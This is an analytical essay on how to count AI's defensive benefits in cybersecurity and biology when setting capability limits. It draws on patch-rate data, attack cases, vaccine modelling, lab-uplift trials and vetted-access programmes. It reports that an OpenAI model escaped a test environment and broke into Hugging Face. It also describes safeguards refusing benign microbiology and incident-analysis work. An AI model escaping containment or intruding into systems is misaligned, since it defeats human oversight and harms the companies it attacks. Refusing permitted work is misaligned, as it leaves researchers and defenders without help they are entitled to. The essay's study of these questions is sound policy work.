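The contest ended once the patches were written, so it provides no evidence about whether patches get installed. It shows that AI can sometimes write a good fix quickly and cheaply, which is necessary but far from sufficient for a large defensive benefit.

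### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a much larger trial, on software people use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could find and fix flaws. The project began with twelve launch partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. The Cloud Security Alliance says the project identified over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its first month.

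Anthropic itself also searched open-source software. By late May it had counted 23,019 flaws, including 6,202 that the model estimated to be of high or critical severity, according to a passage from its update quoted by skybrian (2026) in *Project Glasswing*. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 (about 6%) that maintainers had patched, according to figures from its dashboard reproduced by Openwall (2026), a security group.

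That low share isn't surprising after six weeks, because flaws are usually kept secret for 90 days. Maintainers also seem to have started with the worst flaws. According to a press report reposted on longform.social, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%. If the two sets of figures cover the same period, they had fixed only about 2% of the rest. Counting all flaws equally would therefore understate the benefit somewhat.

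By September, it was harder to attribute the low number of fixes to the project being new. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed Anthropic's ledger five months into the project and found that 202 flaws had been fixed, or 0.8% of the total. Another 2,096 had been reported to a maintainer without a confirmed fix, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. VulnCheck's percentages imply a total of about 26,000. If that total is comparable with the one from May, Anthropic's models found roughly 3,000 more flaws over the summer, while maintainers fixed about 105. At that pace, maintainers would need around six years to clear the 2,096 reports they already have.

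Anthropic blames the shortage of people who can check reports, write patches and get them deployed. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports, and confirming a real flaw takes time even when the report is good. Finding flaws faster doesn't help a maintainer who has 40 unread reports. Writing patches automatically, as the systems in DARPA's contest did, might relieve the shortage, but someone still has to decide whether to trust each patch. Anthropic says in its announcement of the project's expansion that it intends to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches, which seems the right place to spend the money.

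The ledger covers only open-source projects, not the partners' own products. The repair rate for those products may be far higher, because a company can order its engineers to fix something. On the other hand, the numbers may overstate the benefit of Mythos. The security expert Bruce Schneier finds something "fishy" about the data and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, cheaper and more widely available tools could have found many of the same flaws, and the only benefit of using Mythos for those was finding them sooner.

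The project shows fairly clearly that finding flaws has far outpaced fixing them. In September, an estimate of defensive benefit based on the number of flaws found would have been about 130 times too high, even before accounting for users who had not installed the 202 fixes.

### Evidence from attacks

The evidence about attackers has a similar gap between what AI can do in a test and what it achieves in use. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but the practice network, built by the UK AI Security Institute, had no active defenders. The result is good evidence that the model can chain many steps together, but a harm formula should not use 60% as the chance of breaking into a company with a security team.

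Real attacks do face defenders, and the results so far are mixed. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) reviews three cases that made headlines. The AI system Xbow topped a public ranking of people who report flaws, with close to 1,000 submissions, but many of the flaws it found were basic. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work of attacking about 30 targets, but most of the attempts failed. A small group of activists used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government. Maschmeyer notes that they needed more than 1,000 prompts, and that a month earlier another group had stolen more than 15 times as much data without AI.

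These cases support his view that AI makes attacks cheaper without yet making them more damaging. But they include only attacks that someone detected, so they leave out AI-assisted intrusions that nobody noticed, which would be the best evidence against his view.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Maschmeyer's later article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *AI in Cyber Conflict*, emphasises that Hugging Face detected the intruder almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents. The model had been trying flaws so rapidly that it was bound to attract attention. But Maschmeyer also reports that it carried out 17,600 actions over four days, which is hard to reconcile with "almost instantly", and the break-in succeeded. Detection can limit the damage from an attack without preventing it, so a calculation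 of benefits should credit detection only for the damage it averts.

The same episode gave an example of a forgone benefit. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face had to use Chinese models with downloadable weights.

### Who gains, and when

Researchers who try to predict the overall effect reach different conclusions, although they disagree less than it first appears.

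Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term. One of their reasons is that almost any defensive tool, such as a program that finds flaws, can also be used for attack, but that shows only that both sides get the tool. Their better argument is that mistakes hurt defenders more. An attacker whose AI fails can try again or move on to another target, while a defender whose AI writes a bad patch may shut down the system it was meant to protect. People therefore have to check the AI's work, which uses up much of the time it saved. Some of the paper's evidence on capabilities is out of date, because it was written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the strongest models. The argument about checking has held up better, and the experience of maintainers in Project Glasswing supports it.

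Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance but warns that this may change. He worries partly about the price of running the best models. A defender has to search all of its software, while an attacker can pick one part and spend heavily on that. If the best models become expensive enough, only the attacker will be able to afford to run them on the part it targets. DARPA's contest gives some reassurance, because the seven teams together spent less than a cent for each of the 54 million lines of code analysed. But Withers is concerned with future models that need much more computation, and last year's prices don't show what those will cost to run. He also expects attacks to become more effective if AI can run them from start to finish, and thinks unreliable AI will be a bigger handicap for defenders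 than for attackers who don't mind collateral damage. He doesn't regard the outcome as fixed, and wants governments to fund defensive research.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also predicts that attackers will gain first. It argues that AI can help them find flaws, write exploits and deceive employees in fewer, quicker steps, whereas defenders must coordinate across teams and avoid breaking things. It says defenders could later gain a lasting advantage by using AI to monitor and repair their systems continuously, because they can see far more of their own networks than an intruder can. The report is a rapid summary of expert judgement and makes no formal findings. It acknowledges that there are no widely accepted ways to measure how well AI attacks or defends, so its forecast is based on how the work is organised rather than on any measured trend.

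*Deception and Detection*, the journal article behind Maschmeyer's essay, concludes instead that defence has more to gain from automation. He argues that attackers have to deceive while defenders have to detect, and that current AI is good at detecting patterns but bad at deceiving. AI also tends to do better with more data, and the largest organisations have the most. He thinks defenders' advantage will be greatest where states attack large, well-funded organisations.

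One weak spot in his theory is the claim that AI becomes less useful as an attacker moves from finding flaws to writing exploits and manipulating systems. The 32-step result suggests that this limitation is shrinking, though he can fairly reply that a model may complete all 32 steps and still be easy to notice. His prediction also requires defenders to adopt AI and patch the flaws it finds, because otherwise attackers "may still win despite the technology being better suited to the needs of defenders". The open-source part of Glasswing does not currently meet the patching requirement.

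Since the Hugging Face breach, Maschmeyer has described a short-term advantage for attackers while defenders catch up, followed by a long-term advantage for defenders. Guo and colleagues and the National Academies expect something similar. All of them also think the weakest organisations will do badly. The remaining dispute is mainly about how long the attackers' advantage will last and whether strong defenders are already ahead.

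Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is sceptical that there is one answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 other claims about its character, and asked how AI might change each. He judges that some arguments get stronger and others weaker. For example, AI may take over tasks that overwhelm defenders today, but it also adds new and often vulnerable components for them to protect. He calls his evaluations preliminary, and they involve no measurement. According to a CSET summary, defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the tasks that now overwhelm them and they can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

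Lohn declines to give a single answer on whether AI favours defence, and that is the most useful position for anyone setting a capability limit. A regulator needs to estimate whether a particular model, released to particular people, would favour defence for the organisations that criminals will attack with it, rather than whether AI does so in general.

### What could enter a calculation today

For patching, the estimate would be a product of several factors:

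defensive benefit = flaws found × share fixed × share of users who install the fix × chance that attackers would have used the flaw × harm avoided

| Factor | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| Flaws found | About 26,000 in open-source software, by Anthropic's count |
| Share fixed | 0.8% after five months of Glasswing |
| Share of users who install the fix | A guess for these flaws; hospitals average 471 days |
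| Chance that attackers would have used the flaw | A guess |
| Harm avoided for each flaw | A guess, with the same wide errors as estimates of gross harm |

A calculation could include the first two factors now, preferably after an outside auditor has checked them. The others are weaker, and because the factors are multiplied together, a small value for any of them makes the whole benefit small. A cautious regulator could start by crediting only confirmed fixes to widely used software, from the date users install them. Better intrusion detection also deserves some credit, but one well-documented break-in isn't enough to estimate how much.

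To offset the $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues expect from public access to a Mythos-level model, the 202 confirmed fixes would have to avert an average of about $336 million a year each. A few might, if they closed holes in software that runs nearly everywhere, but the average fix is very unlikely to. This comparison understates the benefit to defenders because it leaves out everything the Glasswing partners repaired privately. But it also includes fixes that happened without public access, and a decision about public release should count only the additional patching that release would bring.

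The benefit could still grow a lot. Maintainers may clear the backlog, perhaps with AI-written patches, and a library with almost no serious flaws left would be safer for years. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model describes this outcome once defenders have found and fixed most of the flaws. A regulator who subtracts this benefit from this year's harm is relying on a forecast, because the patches have not been written yet.

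The risk to organisations that can't patch needs to be calculated separately. Some run old equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes, and many can't afford security staff. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 100 hospitals each face a 1% chance of a serious break-in every year, for an expected total of one a year. AI then halves the risk for the 80 hospitals that patch quickly and triples it for the 20 that can't. The expected number of break-ins is now 0.4 a year in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so the total is still one. A net calculation would show no harm from the AI, even though the risk to patients at 20 of the hospitals had tripled.

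## Counting defensive benefits in biology

A maintainer can publish a software patch the day it is written. A vaccine takes much longer because people have to test, manufacture and deliver it first. A patch can also close a hole before an intruder finds it, whereas a vaccine against a new pathogen usually arrives after people have started dying. In the harm formula, faster vaccines reduce the damage from a biological attack but do little to prevent one.

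### From a new pathogen to protection

The Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how slow this process can be. By 25 October 2026 it had caused 10,060 confirmed cases and 4,887 deaths, according to IAVI (2026), a nonprofit that is developing a vaccine against the virus responsible, Bundibugyo. No approved vaccine exists, although the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, was already backing five candidates in August (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). IAVI has worked on the same type of vaccine before, and a partner is adapting a manufacturing process from an existing vaccine against a related Ebola virus. But doses still have to be made and a first safety trial run before the planned trial in Congo can start.

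On 13 September the death toll was just over 3,500, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). About 1,400 people therefore died in the next six weeks, or 33 a day. At that rate, getting an effective vaccine one day sooner would save perhaps 30 lives, or more if the epidemic is still growing when the vaccine arrives. A day saved in design, testing or manufacture has the same benefit, so the value of AI depends on how many days it can cut from the whole process.

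AI can help with every step, but design is the only one that it can do mostly on a computer:

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reading genetic sequences, spotting unusual patterns of illness | Patients have to fall ill, and someone has to collect samples |
| Design | Most of it | Tests in cells and animals |
| Trials | Choosing sites, analysing results | Volunteers' immune responses develop over weeks, and side effects may take longer to appear |
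| Manufacture | Adjusting the production process | Equipping factories, producing each batch and checking it |
| Delivery | Forecasting where people need doses | Transport, cold storage and staff |

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that designing a vaccine takes 10 days, testing it takes 150, and making and delivering it takes 90. An AI that produces the design in an hour shortens the total from 250 days to about 240. Cutting the testing time by a fifth would save three times as much. *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (CEPI, 2026) describes CEPI's effort to shorten testing by keeping trial sites in Africa "warm", with trained staff and equipment in place before an outbreak.

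Still, AI-designed vaccines already exist. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have tested one in people, and Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) describes it as the first designed entirely by AI. The university has also used AI to develop a bird flu vaccine. The News International's *Study reveals AI bird flu vaccine beats stockpiled jab* (2026) reports that all the mice and ferrets given this vaccine survived exposure to a mix of variants, compared with about half of those given the vaccine that many governments stockpile. Human trials of the bird flu vaccine have not yet begun.

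The bird flu vaccine suggests a larger benefit than saving a few days of design. If one vaccine protects against strains that nobody has encountered yet, manufacturers can test and stockpile it before an outbreak. The slow steps would take just as long, but they would be finished before people needed the vaccine. A modeller who credits AI only with faster design during an emergency will miss this benefit. But the credit should depend on the vaccine passing human trials and on someone paying for the stockpile.

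The British government is giving £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly in computing and access to models. The lab will first work on detecting threats early and speeding up vaccines and treatments, according to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A regulator can use these plans to decide where to look for benefits, but not to estimate how large the benefits will be.

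### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI set the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, and the G7 and G20 have supported it. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many lives meeting this goal would have saved in the last pandemic. They fitted a transmission model to each country's excess deaths, then reran it with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, which was 100 days after the virus's genome became public and 232 days before vaccination actually started.

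In this scenario, 8.33 million fewer people die by the end of 2021, a 57% reduction in excess deaths over the period. Roughly 6 million people would still have died, so even complete success for the mission would have prevented only a little over half of the harm from a pandemic like COVID-19.

The estimate also depends on more than a quick design. It assumes that each country's vaccination campaign would have gone at the same pace as the real one, but 232 days earlier, so factories would have needed to produce in the spring of 2020 what they produced that winter. It also assumes that governments would have kept their restrictions in place for just as long. If they had lifted restrictions over two months once enough people were vaccinated, the number of deaths averted would fall to 5.76 million, but countries would have spent an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions. Part of the vaccine's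 benefit would then have been open schools and businesses. A regulator who counts defensive benefits but not economic ones would therefore get a different total depending on how soon governments lifted restrictions.

Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge other uncertainties. For instance, earlier vaccination might have changed how the virus evolved, and they left China out of their analysis. CEPI funded the work and promotes the mission, although the researchers say they were free to choose their scenarios.

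The study doesn't divide the 232 days between design and the other steps. A rough way to work out the share that faster design could claim is to spread the 8.33 million deaths evenly over the days, which gives about 36,000 a day:

| If design took | Share of the 232 days AI could save | Deaths averted by instant design |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.9% | 72,000 |
| 7 days | 3% | 250,000 |
| 30 days | 13% | 1.1 million |

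AI could get credit for even a tenth of the headline figure only if design had taken more than three weeks. However, the value of each day saved depends on timing, and a few weeks can make a much bigger difference when a wave of infections is about to arrive than when it has passed. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, a modelling study of Rio de Janeiro, estimates that starting vaccination 10 days earlier and giving doses about 25% faster could have prevented 15,129 deaths. Starting 30 days earlier at the same faster pace could have prevented 31,657, so the additional 20 days account for about 16,500 of the deaths prevented.

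Better manufacture and delivery offer more than faster design. When Barnsley and colleagues added unlimited supply and better health systems to the mission, the deaths averted rose by 2.68 million to 11.01 million. That increase is more than ten times what designing a vaccine a week faster would have added. In a press release from LSHTM, the London university where he was a student, Barnsley said the mission involves more than developing vaccines faster.

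Converting these figures into money can mislead. Barnsley and colleagues also valued the averted deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is higher in richer countries. High-income countries have 16% of the averted deaths but 57% of the money value. If AI mainly speeds up vaccines for rich countries, the benefit will look much larger in dollars than in lives.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

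An attacker also has slow physical work to do, such as obtaining materials and working in a laboratory without being noticed, but can skip the steps that take vaccine makers longest. A weapon needs no safety trial, and a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Vaccine makers, however, have large expert teams and can work openly.

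AI also helps defenders and attackers in different ways. It mostly saves vaccine designers time, because they already know how to do the work. A would-be attacker may not know how, and the main danger is that AI supplies the missing skill. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that skill it can supply.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. AI also helps beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did even better, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

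The largest test in a laboratory had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the internet-only group.

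So few people finished that we can learn little from this about the size of the effect. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and forecasters had also expected higher rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and biology experts, who on average expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without.

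Beyond the main result, there were signs of a modest benefit from AI. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it is a better guess than zero benefit. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

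The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, including buying materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. These omissions make the absolute success rates too high as estimates for an attacker, but we can infer little from them about how much AI would change those rates.

The same results also limit the benefits anyone can claim. If mid-2025 models barely helped beginners with laboratory work, they barely helped honest beginners. A company can't cite the trial as evidence of low harm while claiming that the same models were transforming laboratory training. It could more reasonably claim benefits for trained scientists, who can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. But trained attackers can do this too, and the trial included no one with such training.

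### What has changed since mid-2025

No one seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. The best newer evidence is a reanalysis of the original trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on one of the hardest tasks, where participants had to make a plan on the computer before doing anything by hand.

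The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that the other plans were often unworkable because the models had given bad advice. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. If all 60 people who attempted the task had started with a good plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed it. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis suggests that bad advice from the models caused some of the failures that had been put down to a lack of manual skill.

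Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is evidence about the models' advice, but nobody has yet measured what novices do with it. Still, findings that AI fails to help are the most likely to become outdated. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims about language models on newer ones. Of these claims, 44% had largely stopped being true and another 34% had weakened. Those that had stopped being true mostly described failures that newer models no longer make.

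Physical skill may also become less of an obstacle. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Automation could further reduce the skill needed. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its supplies and fix breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. Laboratories like this could also shorten some of the physical steps in vaccine development, so the defensive benefit could grow along with the harm.

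The factor of 1.4 is therefore a weak guide for a limit that will apply to next year's models, and the true figure is more likely to be above it than below. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the trial's researchers calls for a new trial every six months and for work to start on trials with experts. Without these trials, regulators will always set limits using data on models that most people have stopped using.

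### Which benefits need the dangerous ability

Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to create a bioweapon also helps create an antidote or a vaccine. That is true of some information, but much of the work between a new pathogen and a vaccinated population doesn't require it. The abilities that most worry biosecurity specialists are troubleshooting work with viruses and designing new pathogens. A limit on these would affect some medical benefits much more than others:

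| Benefit | Main ability it needs | Likely loss if developers block the dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking outbreaks, planning trials | Statistics, reading genetic sequences | Very little |
| Designing a vaccine from known sequences | Protein design | Some, depending on where the limit falls |
| Making vaccines out of modified viruses | Virology troubleshooting | Substantial |
| Designing viruses that kill bacteria | Genome design | Most of it |

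The Cambridge bird flu vaccine is in the second row. Its designers started from sequences that surveillance programmes had already collected, and needed an AI that could find features common to many strains, not one that could make a strain more dangerous.

IAVI's Ebola vaccine is itself a modified virus, so its developers have to grow and alter viruses. Advice on what went wrong in an experiment could save them weeks, but it could also help an attacker. In a recent *Nature* article, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey accept that rules on dangerous research should take account of AI, but want those rules to acknowledge the wider benefits of modifying viruses. People disagree in a similar way about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. IAVI's scientists are experts at a known institution,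 though, so a limit that exempts vetted biologists could preserve most of the benefit of such advice.

The last row covers biological design tools, which are specialised AI models trained on data such as genomes or protein structures instead of ordinary text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. According to the article, a relatively small model can do this work, and similar models could design toxins. A limit on chatbots' answers about virology would not change the benefits or risks of these tools, so anyone estimating the forgone benefit has to specify which kind of model the limit covers.

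Safeguards also block work that needs no dangerous ability. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im by a microbiology researcher, describes asking several models about a method for preparing patients' samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the other models all answered. An expert colleague gave a score of 85% to two answers from downloadable models, and one of those answers cost five cents.

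This was a single question, and the researcher lost only a few minutes. But the refusal protected nobody, because anyone could get the answer elsewhere, and a hospital laboratory allowed to use only one company's models might have lost more. The fault lies in the accuracy of the developer's filter. A better filter could avoid such losses, so it would be a mistake to count them against limits on dangerous abilities.

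### Pandemics with no attacker

The earlier cyber calculation depended on whether defenders got credit for stopping attacks that would have happened without AI. The same choice matters more in biology, because most outbreaks have no attacker. If an AI speeds up vaccine development, it will save people from natural diseases even if nobody uses it to build a weapon.

The case for counting protection against natural outbreaks is strong. A death caused by a late vaccine is the same loss whether the virus came from an animal or a terrorist, and a limit that delays the vaccine contributes to it in either case. Based on officially reported deaths, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. A regulator who counts only protection against deliberate attacks would leave out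 benefits like these.

But only a small part of this belongs in a decision about a capability limit. Suppose the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 is 2% a year, a figure invented for illustration. By the even division above, getting a vaccine seven days sooner would avert about 250,000 deaths in such a pandemic, or 5,000 expected deaths a year. Most vaccine design can continue without dangerous abilities. If a limit on them would remove a tenth of the gain, 500 fewer expected deaths would be averted each year.

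That is still five times the tolerance of 100 deaths in the earlier example, so it is too large to ignore. The estimate of harm depends just as much on guesses. A model that adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. With these numbers, the limit is worth having. It isn't worth having if the chance of an attack is one in 50,000, or if the limit would remove half of the gain in vaccine speed. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to rule those values out.

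The calculation would be easier if developers could show which abilities their vaccine work depends on. At present, regulators have to guess. A laboratory could measure this dependence by giving one group of vaccine researchers a model with the dangerous abilities blocked and another group the full model, then comparing how long each group takes to reach a candidate ready for animal tests. This trial would be far easier to run than one on attackers, since the participants could do their normal jobs.

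## Restricting access to keep benefits and reduce misuse

A developer can help vaccine researchers with viruses but refuse the same help to the public, or offer a hacking tool only to security teams that pass a background check. With these options, a regulator has to weigh the harm each restriction prevents against the benefit lost, as in the level 4 example.

In that example, refusing all security questions cuts the harm to 80 deaths a year and the benefits to the equivalent of 105 deaths prevented. Exempting vetted users brings the benefits back up to 315, a gain of 210, but some of those users will misuse the model or let somebody else into their accounts. A regulator who weighs harm against benefit would accept the exemption as long as this misuse causes fewer than 210 deaths a year. A regulator who limits gross harm to the tolerance of 100 could accept only 20 more deaths, because harm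 already stands at 80, and so might still allow an exemption but would require much stricter vetting.

### Vetting defenders

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company accepts that restrictions have hampered honest work because defenders and attackers often make the same requests, and proposes to judge the person as well as the request. In April it added higher tiers and a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuses less and can examine software without its source code. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. In November, according to OpenAI's help pages, the rules were as follows:

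| Access | Who can apply | GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model | Specialised hacking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No vetting | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Individuals who want Blue must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity, and sign in with a physical security key. Members of either tier may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

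OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Red comes close to doing that, since OpenAI reviews every application and individuals can't apply. It is hard to see how a company could offer its most dangerous tools selectively without making such decisions.

One Blue user's experience shows why it is hard to decide whom to admit. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a start-up's technology chief who looks for software flaws as a hobby, joined by uploading a photo of his driver's license. In two hours, GPT-5.6 Sol found him a flaw that could have let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. The maintainers have since patched it. Justicz would have been excluded from a programme open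 only to large companies. But checking a photo of a license won't stop many criminals from joining, because although it may deter people who fear being traced, it can't establish what they intend to do. The security key addresses a different problem, the theft of an honest user's account.

### What vetted defenders have achieved

OpenAI said in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Its figures for open-source software are more informative. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, compared with fixes for 0.8% of the flaws in the Project Glasswing ledger. The two companies may count findings differently, and OpenAI's partner Trail of Bits, a security firm, checks the findings and helps test patches before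 maintainers see them. Much of the benefit may come from that expert labour, which would be just as useful with a less restricted model.

The most persuasive single case is from Poland, where the national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already observed. The case is persuasive because attackers were already active, whereas estimates of defensive benefit usually depend on guessing whether attackers would ever have used a flaw.

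Stronger models find more software flaws. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, released to selected partners in November, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its maker, Mozilla, classed as high-severity. Mozilla has begun to release updates. Crediting these discoveries to restricted access would require showing that the models already available to everyone would have missed the flaws.

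### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, but at first it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers (*Path to Astra*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

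Other customers can still use Astra to review code for security problems and to write patches. They mainly lose help with exploits and with staging attacks to test a system. Defenders sometimes need exploits too, because a working exploit is the best proof that a reported flaw is real, and overworked maintainers have little time for reports without proof.

OpenAI said that access through Blue would follow. More than two months later, Blue users still had Astra only with its standard safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on the change. A lone maintainer therefore can't apply for Astra's full security help. They can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, so they lose whatever security help Astra could give beyond that.

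The release was a few weeks late, partly because OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. Individual defenders have already lost more time waiting for full access than they lost to the late release.

### The cost of refusals

For people without special access, developers train the model to decline dangerous requests and run classifiers, separate programs that block traffic that looks dangerous. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anterola and colleagues aimed to cut attackers' exposure to 1.5% of what public access would give them. If OpenAI's tests were representative of real attackers, which nobody has shown, then to meet that target the other safeguards would have to stop about 82% of the requests Astra doesn't refuse.

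Even an accurate filter can refuse many more honest requests than malicious ones, because nearly all requests are honest. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one in every 1,000 security requests is malicious, and that a filter blocks 90% of the malicious ones and 2% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 malicious ones and about 20,000 honest ones, or about 22 for each malicious one. The filter is worth having if blocking a malicious request prevents at least 22 times as much harm as answering an honest one would have done good. That is more plausible for requests for help breaking into a hospital's computers than for beginners' questions about passwords. If vetted users sent half the honest requests and were exempt from the filter, the ratio would fall to about 11.

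Developers don't seem to have published the number this calculation needs most, the share of legitimate requests they refuse. The nearest thing is a test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which measures how often models complete requests for advanced techniques, such as combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
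| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Refusing these requests is justified when the person asking is a stranger, since attackers want the same techniques. But when a Blue user has permission to test a system, nearly every refusal blocks legitimate work. Passing the Blue checks unblocked almost none of that work, because Blue access removes the separate filters but the model is still trained to refuse. Blue access presumably helps more with routine work, which this test didn't cover.

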